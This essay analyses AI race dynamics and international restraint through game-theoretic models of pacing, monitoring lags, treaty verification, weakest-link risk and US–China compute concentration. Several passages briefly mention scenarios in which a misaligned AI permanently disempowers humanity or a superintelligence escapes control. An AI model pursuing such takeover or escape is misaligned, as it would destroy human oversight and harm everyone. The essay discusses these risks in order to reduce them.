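At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any time. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which such disasters arrive, and it either stays the same or rises as the leader gets further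 above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α greater than β. The firm discounts future profits at rate r. *Racing* means developing at speed 1. For two firms that are both at the threshold, *pacing* means advancing with it at speed g.

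With a constant hazard, two comparisons determine the outcome. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress takes nothing extra away. Each of these gains has to be set against the hazard, which gives three regions:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Pacing can't last, since either firm would earn more in a race even if the other joined it.
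- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

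These regions are closely related to the one-shot games. Suppose each firm had to choose between racing and pacing once and for all, with no chance to respond. Let α be 2, β be 1, r be 3 and g be 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The payoffs, measured relative to current profit, are then:

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game without responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | Deadlock |
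| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game |

So firms in the middle region start in a prisoner's dilemma, and pacing becomes stable only because they can observe and respond to each other's actions. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger is enough to sustain pacing there. Each firm must still expect the other to pace, because racing remains the best response to a firm that races.

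Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.4. A hazard of 0.6, which was near the bottom of the middle region, is then above the upper cutoff.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability as it develops. Real companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag L, until deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up from g to 1 builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead throughout the race that follows.

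Below the lower cutoff, no monitoring, however fast, can sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because a firm whose rival is pacing would rather pace too, even if nobody would ever catch it racing. In between, the speed of detection decides: pacing survives only if L is no longer than a critical value, L*. With a constant hazard, the cheat's payoff is a weighted average of T and P, as it was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a longer lag puts more of the weight on T. Setting this average equal to R gives

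L* = T × ln[(T − P) / (T − R)].

With the same values of α, β, r and g:

| Hazard | T | R | P | L* | Cheat's extra profit when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 84% |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so L* can't be read as months or years. The last column instead compares the cheat's profit with what it would have earned by pacing. The rival's response must take effect before cheating has raised that profit by more than 9% at a hazard of 0.6, or 84% at a hazard of 0.9.

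Raising the hazard by half thus makes the permissible lag about seven times as long. Evidence that convinces both sides of the danger can therefore partly replace inspection. If the two sides disagree about the danger, monitoring must be fast enough to deter the less worried side.

More rivalry also lengthens the permissible lag, because a permanent race is a harsher punishment when a rival's progress does more damage. At a hazard of 0.75, raising β from 1 to 1.5 increases L* from 0.27 to 0.37.

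Some of the model's assumptions make L* look too generous for AI. A hidden model earns nothing until its owner deploys it, whereas a real company or government could use one to speed up its own research. No firm can go faster than speed 1, so a lead cannot speed up later progress. The rival also always discovers the breach when the lag ends. Another assumption, that a disaster costs these firms only their profits, has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to keep to a safe pace if they also cared about the losses to society, and one hopes that governments do.

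Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with evaluators who work inside the companies and track research before deployment, such as the evaluation group METR. Amodei's first step, placing outside evaluators inside each company, would also shorten it. For this to work between the United States and China, each government would have to accept evaluators whom the other trusts.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, measure the speed of detection by what it does to a cheat's chance of winning. They study treaties that rely on secure processors attached to AI chips, which could report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. Keeping the treaty is worth 1, winning a race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first state to cheat otherwise wins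 with probability w, the treaty is stable when

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, the treaty holds as long as detection is fast enough to keep w below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that their system could do this. But if winning is worth 2, w must stay below 56%, so cheating would have to bring hardly any advantage. With U at 1.5, a risk of catastrophe above one-third makes the treaty stable however slow detection is. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U, which would be two-thirds, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/U.)

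They also find a drawback to chips that block violations instead of only reporting them. A state that finds a way around the block can pull ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked, so w may be higher than under a treaty that relies on reporting. But a reporting treaty leaves every member with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so any of them could start racing at full speed as soon as the treaty broke down.

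### Confirming that a rival has stopped

States that are already racing also need to know whether the other side has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines this problem in a model of two racing firms, each of which can stop permanently. When one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the other firm keeps racing, so the firm that stopped loses ground while the risk of disaster continues.

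If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's worked example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, even though a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. The threshold is this lenient because the firms are patient and value a safe future so highly that even a small chance of the rival finding out in time makes it worthwhile to stop first.

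The picture changes when a firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. Suppose each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at about 8%. The average delay then has a strange effect:

- If it is longer than about 2.3, both can stop together at an agreed moment, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
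- If it is shorter than about 0.56, a firm gains by stopping first when it expects a willing rival to race until it hears the news.

If each firm can learn somewhat faster whether the other has stopped, it loses little by racing until it can confirm that the other has, and when both firms wait for this, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is much faster. At least when trust is low, better monitoring can therefore undermine a pause unless it is fast enough to make the pause secure. The exact figures depend on the example. A treaty could reduce the problem by having inspectors confirm both shutdowns at once, so that neither side has to stop first.

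### Knowing how far along a rival is

Monitoring can reveal more than whether a state is keeping its word. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask what happens when two states that are already racing learn each other's capabilities. In their model, each state divides its effort between speed and safety. State i has capability x<sub>i</sub> and chooses a safety level s<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, which leaves it with a performance k<sub>i</sub> of x<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>. It wins with probability

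e<sup>mk<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>j</sub></sup>).

The winner then uses the technology, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s<sub>i</sub>. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. Luck matters a lot when m is low, and the better performer almost always wins when m is very high.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At the extreme, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by η, a measure of how much it minds losing, up to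 a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 brings a 50% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90% risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American programme. Secrecy could be just as harmful. In the same period Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own rapidly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases don't test the model, because other explanations fit each of them. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, might not have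 raced even if they had known.

A wide gap isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model of races for risky technologies, finds that a state that is behind holds off using a dangerous technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap in that model increases the risk when hostility is high.

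The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness rises as the path to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government began spending heavily on speed. If AI follows the same course, publishing how close two rivals are will become more dangerous as they approach the goal, which is also when a breach must be detected fastest in RAND's model. Inspectors could promptly report whether each state has stayed under an agreed cap while keeping what they learn about each state's capabilities confidential.

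## Whether one defector is enough to cause the catastrophe

In RAND's model, both countries bear the full cost c if either one races, and the cost is no higher if both do. If catastrophe works that way, an AI limit has to bind every country that could race. If each racer adds to the danger, a limit that binds most of them provides much of the safety. This difference also changes the structure of the game, because it determines how much a country reduces the danger by holding back while its rival races.

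### How four dangers add up

The clearest case in which one defector is enough is when a developer loses control of a very capable system. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses, gives the example of a single organization that deploys a powerful AI with the wrong goals and permanently disempowers humanity. Safety then depends on the least careful developer, which makes it a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1983) observed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that each participant has a veto over the total amount of such a good. A limit on these systems therefore has to include everyone who can build one.

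One defector may not be enough in two cases. AI Safety Fundamentals also describes a scenario in which many businesses, though a small share of the total, deploy somewhat capable systems with the wrong goals. No single business is decisive, so the danger is closer to an aggregate-effort problem, and stopping most of these deployments would help. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing. Under that assumption, only the winner's system matters, so a careless developer does no harm if it has no chance of coming first.

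Misuse of openly released models is also a weakest-link danger. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can't recall the copies. If one published model can help someone build a biological weapon, how carefully other companies guard theirs makes little difference. Millions of people might misuse such a model, but a limit only has to bind the far fewer developers able to train and publish one, and it has to bind them before the release.

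A general race that erodes care is closest to an aggregate-effort problem, because the pressure comes from all the close rivals together, with the leaders counting for most. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on responsible AI, finds that papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly on whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. As an example of this pressure, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to Anthropic's proposals, which allow a developer to lower its safeguards if another passes a capability threshold without such safeguards. A limit has to bind enough of the close rivals that those left outside no longer set the pace.

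Safety research that anyone can use is a best-shot good, since one team that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI can publish it for everybody. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, because safety research may otherwise be underfunded. A few rich countries could pay for this on their own. But a discovery prevents a catastrophe only where developers use it. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, getting every developer to use the discovery is again a weakest-link problem.

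### If each racer adds half the danger

Abraham and colleagues mention that a second racer might add to the risk, but they don't work out the consequences. Suppose, in a variation that is not theirs, that each racer adds c/2. Joint racing still costs both countries c, but a lone racer now costs them only half as much. Write K again for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the average gain from racing while the rival holds back. The two comparisons that determine the game are then:

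| | One racer causes all of c (RAND) | Each racer adds c/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from racing if the rival restrains (T − R) | K − c | K − c/2 |
| Gain from racing if the rival races (P − S) | K | K − c/2 |

In RAND's version, holding back while the rival races removes none of the danger, which rules out harmony. In the variation, a country that holds back reduces the danger by c/2 whatever its rival does. It faces a prisoner's dilemma if K exceeds c/2 and harmony if K is smaller, so the assurance game no longer occurs.

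With the earlier values of A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, K is 16:

| c | RAND's version | Each racer adds c/2 | T, R, P and S in the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | 71, 60, 50, 39 |
| 20 | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | 66, 60, 40, 34 |
| 40 | Assurance game | Harmony | 56, 60, 20, 24 |

When c is 20, the countries in RAND's version need 80% confidence in each other, which good monitoring might supply. In the variation, a country gains 6 by cheating even if it is certain its rival will comply, so the treaty also needs an expected penalty of more than 6. When c is 40, RAND's countries still need 40% confidence in each other, while those in the variation need no treaty. So when each racer adds to the danger, moderate dangers are harder to control than in RAND's version, and severe ones are easier.

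The even split is a special case. Suppose a lone racer causes a share f of the total cost c, and a second racer causes the rest. If f is more than a half, the game is again an assurance game when c is between K/f and K/(1 − f). When f is 0.9, that range is from about 18 to 160.

If f is less than a half, the game in the middle range is chicken. A low f might describe a danger that comes mostly from rivalry, because a developer with no competitor has little reason to cut corners. In the extreme case where a lone racer is harmless and c is 40, T is 76, R is 60, S is 44 and P is 20. Detecting a breach may do little to deter it in this game, because the rival's best reply is to keep to the limit.

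The same change has a similar effect in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In its model, restraint means nobody builds superintelligence, and losing is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when a system has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, and an assurance game above that. In a comment below the essay, its author adds that harmony, where each country would hold back regardless of the other, becomes possible if the loser's system can cause a catastrophe too. If the two systems carry equal and independent risks, the race is an assurance game only between 10% and about 11%, and harmony above that.

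### Independent risks

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that each of n developers has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and call these chances p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>. The world stays safe only if none of them does, which has probability

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%. The risk falls to 34% if one stops, 27% if two stop, 19% if three stop and 10% if four stop. Binding four of the five therefore removes three-quarters of the risk, but hardly anyone would call the remaining 10% risk from the one holdout safe.

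Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, study risks of this kind, in which a disaster can happen only once. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. An airline that pays for screening can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from one that does not screen. For two identical airlines that each face a risk p and a loss L, universal screening and no screening are both equilibria when the cost of screening lies between p(1 − p)L and pL.

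The same condition holds for two AI developers if K, the cost of protection, is the gain each gives up by not racing. With K at 16 and p at 10%, the game is an assurance game only if the loss is between 160 and about 178. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a harmony game. With p at 50%, the range widens to between 32 and 64. As p approaches 100%, the upper limit disappears, which gives RAND's version. How much of the problem is one of trust therefore depends on how likely a single racer is to cause the catastrophe.

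With more developers, one developer's decision to stop can change what is best for the others. In the five-developer example, the first to stop reduces the risk by less than 7 percentage points and the last by 10. Suppose racing is worth 16 to each developer, however many others race, and each loses 200 in a catastrophe. When four rivals are racing, a developer that stops reduces its expected loss by only about 13, which is less than the 16 it gives up, so all five race. If a treaty makes two of them stop, each of the remaining three can reduce its expected loss by 16.2 by stopping, so they stop as well. Heal and Kunreuther call this *tipping* and show that a small group can sometimes tip everyone else.

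Tipping also works in reverse. If the loss is 170 instead of 200, each of the five still does best by holding back if the others do. But a single holdout lowers the value of restraint for each of the other four from 17 to 15.3, less than the 16 each could gain by racing. One defector can therefore make the whole agreement collapse, even when its own racing would probably not cause a catastrophe.

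The product formula assumes that the risks are independent, but AI developers use similar methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers this problem for safety techniques. If each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. A shared weakness would make this far more likely. If five developers would all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is 10% whether one or all five are racing. The danger is then a pure weakest link, because stopping four of them would not reduce the risk.

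Competition is another way one developer's risk can depend on what the others do. A developer with a 10% risk in a crowded race might take more care once its rivals have stopped, and cut its risk to, say, 2%. With five such developers, binding four would then cut the total risk from 41% to 2%. Before settling for partial participation, governments would therefore want to know whether the developers left outside are careless because they are racing or for some other reason.

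### AI safety as a global public good

In 2016, AI Impacts classified in these terms what it called friendly AI, meaning safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. It considered a future in which governments lead development, but noted that technology companies were leading it at the time.

AI Impacts classed the technical work of making superintelligence safe as a single best effort problem, like deflecting an asteroid, and expected some government to make a serious attempt if no race got in the way. It classed preventing a country or faction from capturing the benefits as a mutual restraint problem, which it thought much harder. It hoped for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, perhaps with a treaty among the countries capable of building superintelligence. This classification leaves out the weakest-link problem of getting every developer to use a safe method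 once one is found.

In March 2025, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the University of Oxford and several other institutions, including two Chinese universities, returned to the question. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, conclude that AI safety consists of several connected public goods, and they find a use for each of the three rules:

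- **Aggregate effort** suits the joint development of standards for assessing safety. They compare this to the regulation of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.
- **Weakest link** suits basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they would give priority in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI.
- **Single best shot** suits breakthroughs, such as mathematical methods for proving that a system behaves as intended.

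The first two are less distinct than they appear in the list. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation in standards partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with looser rules. If one such country could host a dangerous project, standards have a weakest link too.

They also discuss several objections to calling AI safety a global public good. The first is that if safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less responsible for it. But there is no reason to spread the blame for a weakest-link danger, where one developer's failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, because each capable developer is answerable for the whole result. The objection is more convincing when safety depends on aggregate effort, because any one contribution can then look too small to matter.

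Another objection to the best-shot case is that it assumes the rest of the world can use whatever the best team finds. Safety research and capability research overlap, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Understanding a model better, for instance, may help people both to supervise it and to make it more powerful. Rival governments may then refuse to share results, even though everyone would be safer if they did. Companies may also invest less if others expect them to give their discoveries away. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with work that adds little to capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms.

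The last objection is about fairness. Poorer countries did little to create the danger, and strict rules could delay their access to a technology they need for development. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the climate negotiations, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

### Who has to take part

Scher and colleagues make the strongest case for universal coverage. They write that a single superintelligence built by a state outside their draft treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan and Israel staying out and North Korea leaving. By their reasoning, an AI treaty could not survive even one such exception. Their draft therefore requires each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures to prevent development in states outside the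 treaty.

Universal coverage doesn't require every state to make the same promise, though. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries. A state without the chips, power or engineers to train a frontier model doesn't add to the danger by refusing to promise restraint. But it might host somebody else's data centre, so other states need it to promise to keep such projects out and to report large shipments of chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes where AI researchers from around the world agree, says that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries.

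Requiring every state to sign also lets any one of them demand payment for its signature or delay the treaty until it gets its way. A signature doesn't guarantee restraint either, because a state might continue the restricted work in secret through classified programmes or private companies, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns. A treaty with 190 members and no inspections could therefore leave more danger than one with five members and good inspections.

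The number of states that matter is likely to grow, however. AI Safety Fundamentals describes how quickly others caught up with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The Chinese company Huawei released a model of comparable size about a year later, and within another six months roughly six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel. Some researchers thought the Chinese models performed significantly worse despite their size. But as chips and algorithms improve, a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so a treaty that covers every dangerous developer today may not do so in five years.

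*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models a setting in which new developers keep arriving. Verified members contribute to a shared capacity for inspections and sanctions, which is the sum of their contributions. Each new member therefore makes the group stronger, and no single outsider can ruin it. This describes enforcement reasonably well, since enforcement depends on total effort. Safety may not add up in the same way, because an alliance strong enough to punish almost any developer can still fail to notice the one project that causes a catastrophe.

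Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the reliability of a total-effort system depends on the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs, while the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the participant with the least. Each newcomer might be the most willing to contribute so far, or the least, so total-effort systems become more reliable as participants join and weakest-link systems become less reliable.

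Under the product formula, five developers that each carry a 1% risk produce a total risk of about 5%. Fifty such developers produce a total of about 40%, and each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.1% to bring the total back to 5%. A treaty with growing membership would therefore need stricter rules for each member just to keep the total risk from rising.

Varian also finds that the two kinds of good need different penalties. When the outcome depends on total effort, the authorities need only fine the participant that can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to the harm that a failure does to the others. When it depends on the weakest link, they must set a standard of care for everyone and penalize whoever falls below it. After an AI catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect a fine, so the authorities would have to penalize any breach of the standard, whether or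 not it caused harm.

Governments could also restrict the supply of chips and protect trained models from theft. This would slow the growth in the number of states able to cause a catastrophe, leaving fewer to recruit into an agreement and inspect. Or governments could try to make a single failure less destructive. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails, because preparation benefits everyone while a few organizations pay for it. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. That could keep some cyberattacks or outbreaks from becoming catastrophes, so that one defector would no longer be enough to cause one. It would probably do little against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

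## Whether one or two leading states could supply restraint for everyone

A limit should be easier to agree on when it has to bind fewer states. The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so they might be able to keep everyone else safe too by limiting their own development, as a rich landowner might pay for a dyke that also protects the neighbours.

### When one member of a group will pay

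The economist Mancur Olson examined this possibility in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Large groups often fail to provide a public good because each member would lose more by contributing than it would gain. An exception is a *privileged group*, in which one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone.

Suppose a research programme on controlling advanced AI costs 10 and is worth 12 to the largest state, 6 to the next largest and 2 to each of three small ones. The largest state pays the whole cost and still gains 2, while the others pay nothing. If the programme were worth only 8 to the largest state, no state would fund it alone. The two largest could still fund it together, since it would be worth 14 to them jointly, but they would have to agree on a split in which the largest pays between 4 and 8.

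The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a similar argument about the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the Great Depression was so severe because Britain could no longer stabilize the system and the United States would not. Political scientists developed this into *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that a stable, open world economy needs one dominant state, or hegemon. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) describes a version in which the hegemon takes on the burden of maintaining this order because it gains most from open markets. The hegemon may tolerate small countries that contribute nothing, or coerce others into opening their economies.

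Duncan Snidal replied in "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985) that the theory assumes states can't act collectively. If they can, a small group can take over from a declining hegemon, and the result may be better overall, with the benefits shared more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported this conclusion but found Snidal's argument for it weak and offered another model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, discusses a further criticism, that free trade isn't a public good because countries can shut each other out of their markets. This criticism doesn't apply to avoiding an AI catastrophe, since no country can be excluded from the benefit when others avoid one.

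In Hausken and Plümper's model, several combinations of states could share the leadership, and each state prefers one in which others bear the burden. So two leading states that both want a limit may still fail to agree on one. But Keohane (1982) notes in *The Demand for International Regimes* that relatively large actors have more incentive both to provide collective goods and to organize their provision. A state that can't supply restraint alone might still bring the others together.

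### The smallest group worth joining

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling defines k as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. They do better than if no one held back, though those who stay out do better still. In Barrett's ten-country game, k is 5. If no country cooperates, all ten get 0, but if five cooperate, those five get 1 each and the other five get 5 each.

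For AI, k depends on how the risks combine. In the earlier example of five developers with independent 10% risks, each gains 16 from racing and loses 200 in a catastrophe. If two of them stop, each gives up 16 but reduces its expected loss by almost 28, so k is 2. If all five would fail in exactly the same circumstances, k is 5.

Newcomers can also change k. Schelling compares whalers who limit their catch with shipowners who pay for a lighthouse. If enough others hunt without limit, whalers who hold back cannot gain, however many of them there are. The lighthouse keeps its full value to the shipowners no matter how many free riders use it. A leader can fund safety research alone because it is like the lighthouse, but restraint is like the whaling agreement whenever outsiders can cause the catastrophe themselves.

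Schelling also shows that grouping the players can change the game. Suppose Barrett's ten countries form two blocs of five and each bloc decides as one. Every country gets 6 if both blocs restrain and 0 if both race. If only one bloc races, its members get 5 and the others get 1. Restraint is best for each bloc whatever the other does, so grouping turns the prisoner's dilemma among ten countries into a harmony game between two blocs. With six countries in two blocs of three, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

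This only works if each bloc can control its members. A government that can bind all its AI companies already acts as a bloc. But Chatham House, a British think tank, says that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions. The United States would therefore need the power to stop its own developers before it could offer China their restraint.

### Are the United States and China a privileged pair?

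AI computing power is very concentrated, and the United States has far more of it than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

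Poleg finds that the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Their lead over everyone else is much shorter when measured in time, because some developers publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, and the lag in hacking ability that October at six to seven. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The leading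 companies also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

So the two countries could probably halt most progress at the frontier for a while, and they would be a privileged pair if they gained more than they lost by doing so, even while others carried on. Chatham House doubts that the United States sees a halt this way, arguing that the country has no incentive to accept an international limit when it can regulate its own companies. But domestic regulation cannot stop a Chinese developer from causing a catastrophe, which gives the United States a reason to want a treaty.

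A third entrant would weaken the pair's agreement. Suppose the United States and China each control one of the developers with independent 10% risks described earlier. If one country holds back, the other cuts its expected loss by 20 if it does the same. With one outsider racing, the reduction is 18; with two it is 16.2, and with three it is 14.6. Racing is worth 16 to each country, so the agreement survives two outsiders but not three. With three, the two countries would still rather stop together than race together, but each gains by cheating. These figures assume that outsiders race whatever the pair does and can't win the prize themselves. An outsider close behind could overtake the two countries if they paused, which would break the agreement sooner.

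Other countries might instead follow the example of the United States and China, as in Heal and Kunreuther's model of tipping. Schelling points out that the opposite could happen, because a coalition well above the minimum size leaves the rest with no reason to form their own. If the United States and China removed most of the danger, other countries might decide to tolerate what remained.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will own about 15% of AI computing power in 2031, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. Even a small share can matter, because a developer's ability to build a dangerous system depends on the absolute amount of computing power it has. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the world total has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a region with 5% of the total has as much as the whole world had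 two and a half years earlier. Whether this makes the region a serious entrant depends on how quickly the amount needed to build a dangerous system is rising or falling.

The leading states have some control over entry because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. However, Epoch AI finds that most existing AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so a newcomer might be able to rent or buy much of it.

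### Pausing first, paying others and coercing them

A leader can try to get others to hold back by pausing first, paying them or coercing them. Pausing first needs no agreement, and Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay training its next model is a small example. Pausing achieves little if any developer can cause the catastrophe with the systems it already has. But if the danger depends on the most capable system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader can remove the danger on its own until the follower catches up.

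The size of the lead therefore determines how much time a pause gains. For the United States as a whole, the open-weight comparisons and Scher and colleagues' estimate suggest roughly three to ten months. The gain could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would soon have less to copy. A pause by a single company gains less time, since its nearest rival may be another American company only weeks behind.

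Paying other states to hold back works best when the leading state is the more worried one. The two governments in RAND's model put their losses from a race at 10 and 40. Joint restraint is worth 60 to each, but the less worried government gets 66 by racing alone. If the more worried government paid 7 for verified restraint, the less worried one would get 67 by holding back, which would turn its prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The more worried government would keep 53, far more than the 20 it expects from a race.

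The leading states could offer other states access to AI services in return for restraint. Chatham House reports that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules, so a fairly modest offer may be enough. Offering chips is riskier, because the recipient could use them to race later. Rewarding restraint also gives other states a reason to start AI projects, or exaggerate the ones they have, so that they can be rewarded for stopping.

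Coercion avoids this problem if the target believes the threat. A threat to abandon restraint is no more believable here than in Barrett's ten-country game, because carrying it out would harm the cooperating members themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. They need a penalty that falls mainly on the offender, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

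American export controls show how far one state can restrain another, although their purpose has been to slow China down rather than to secure a mutual limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. These figures leave out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which Epoch AI notes the controls generally permit. Controls like these can shrink and delay a rival's programme but are unlikely to stop it.

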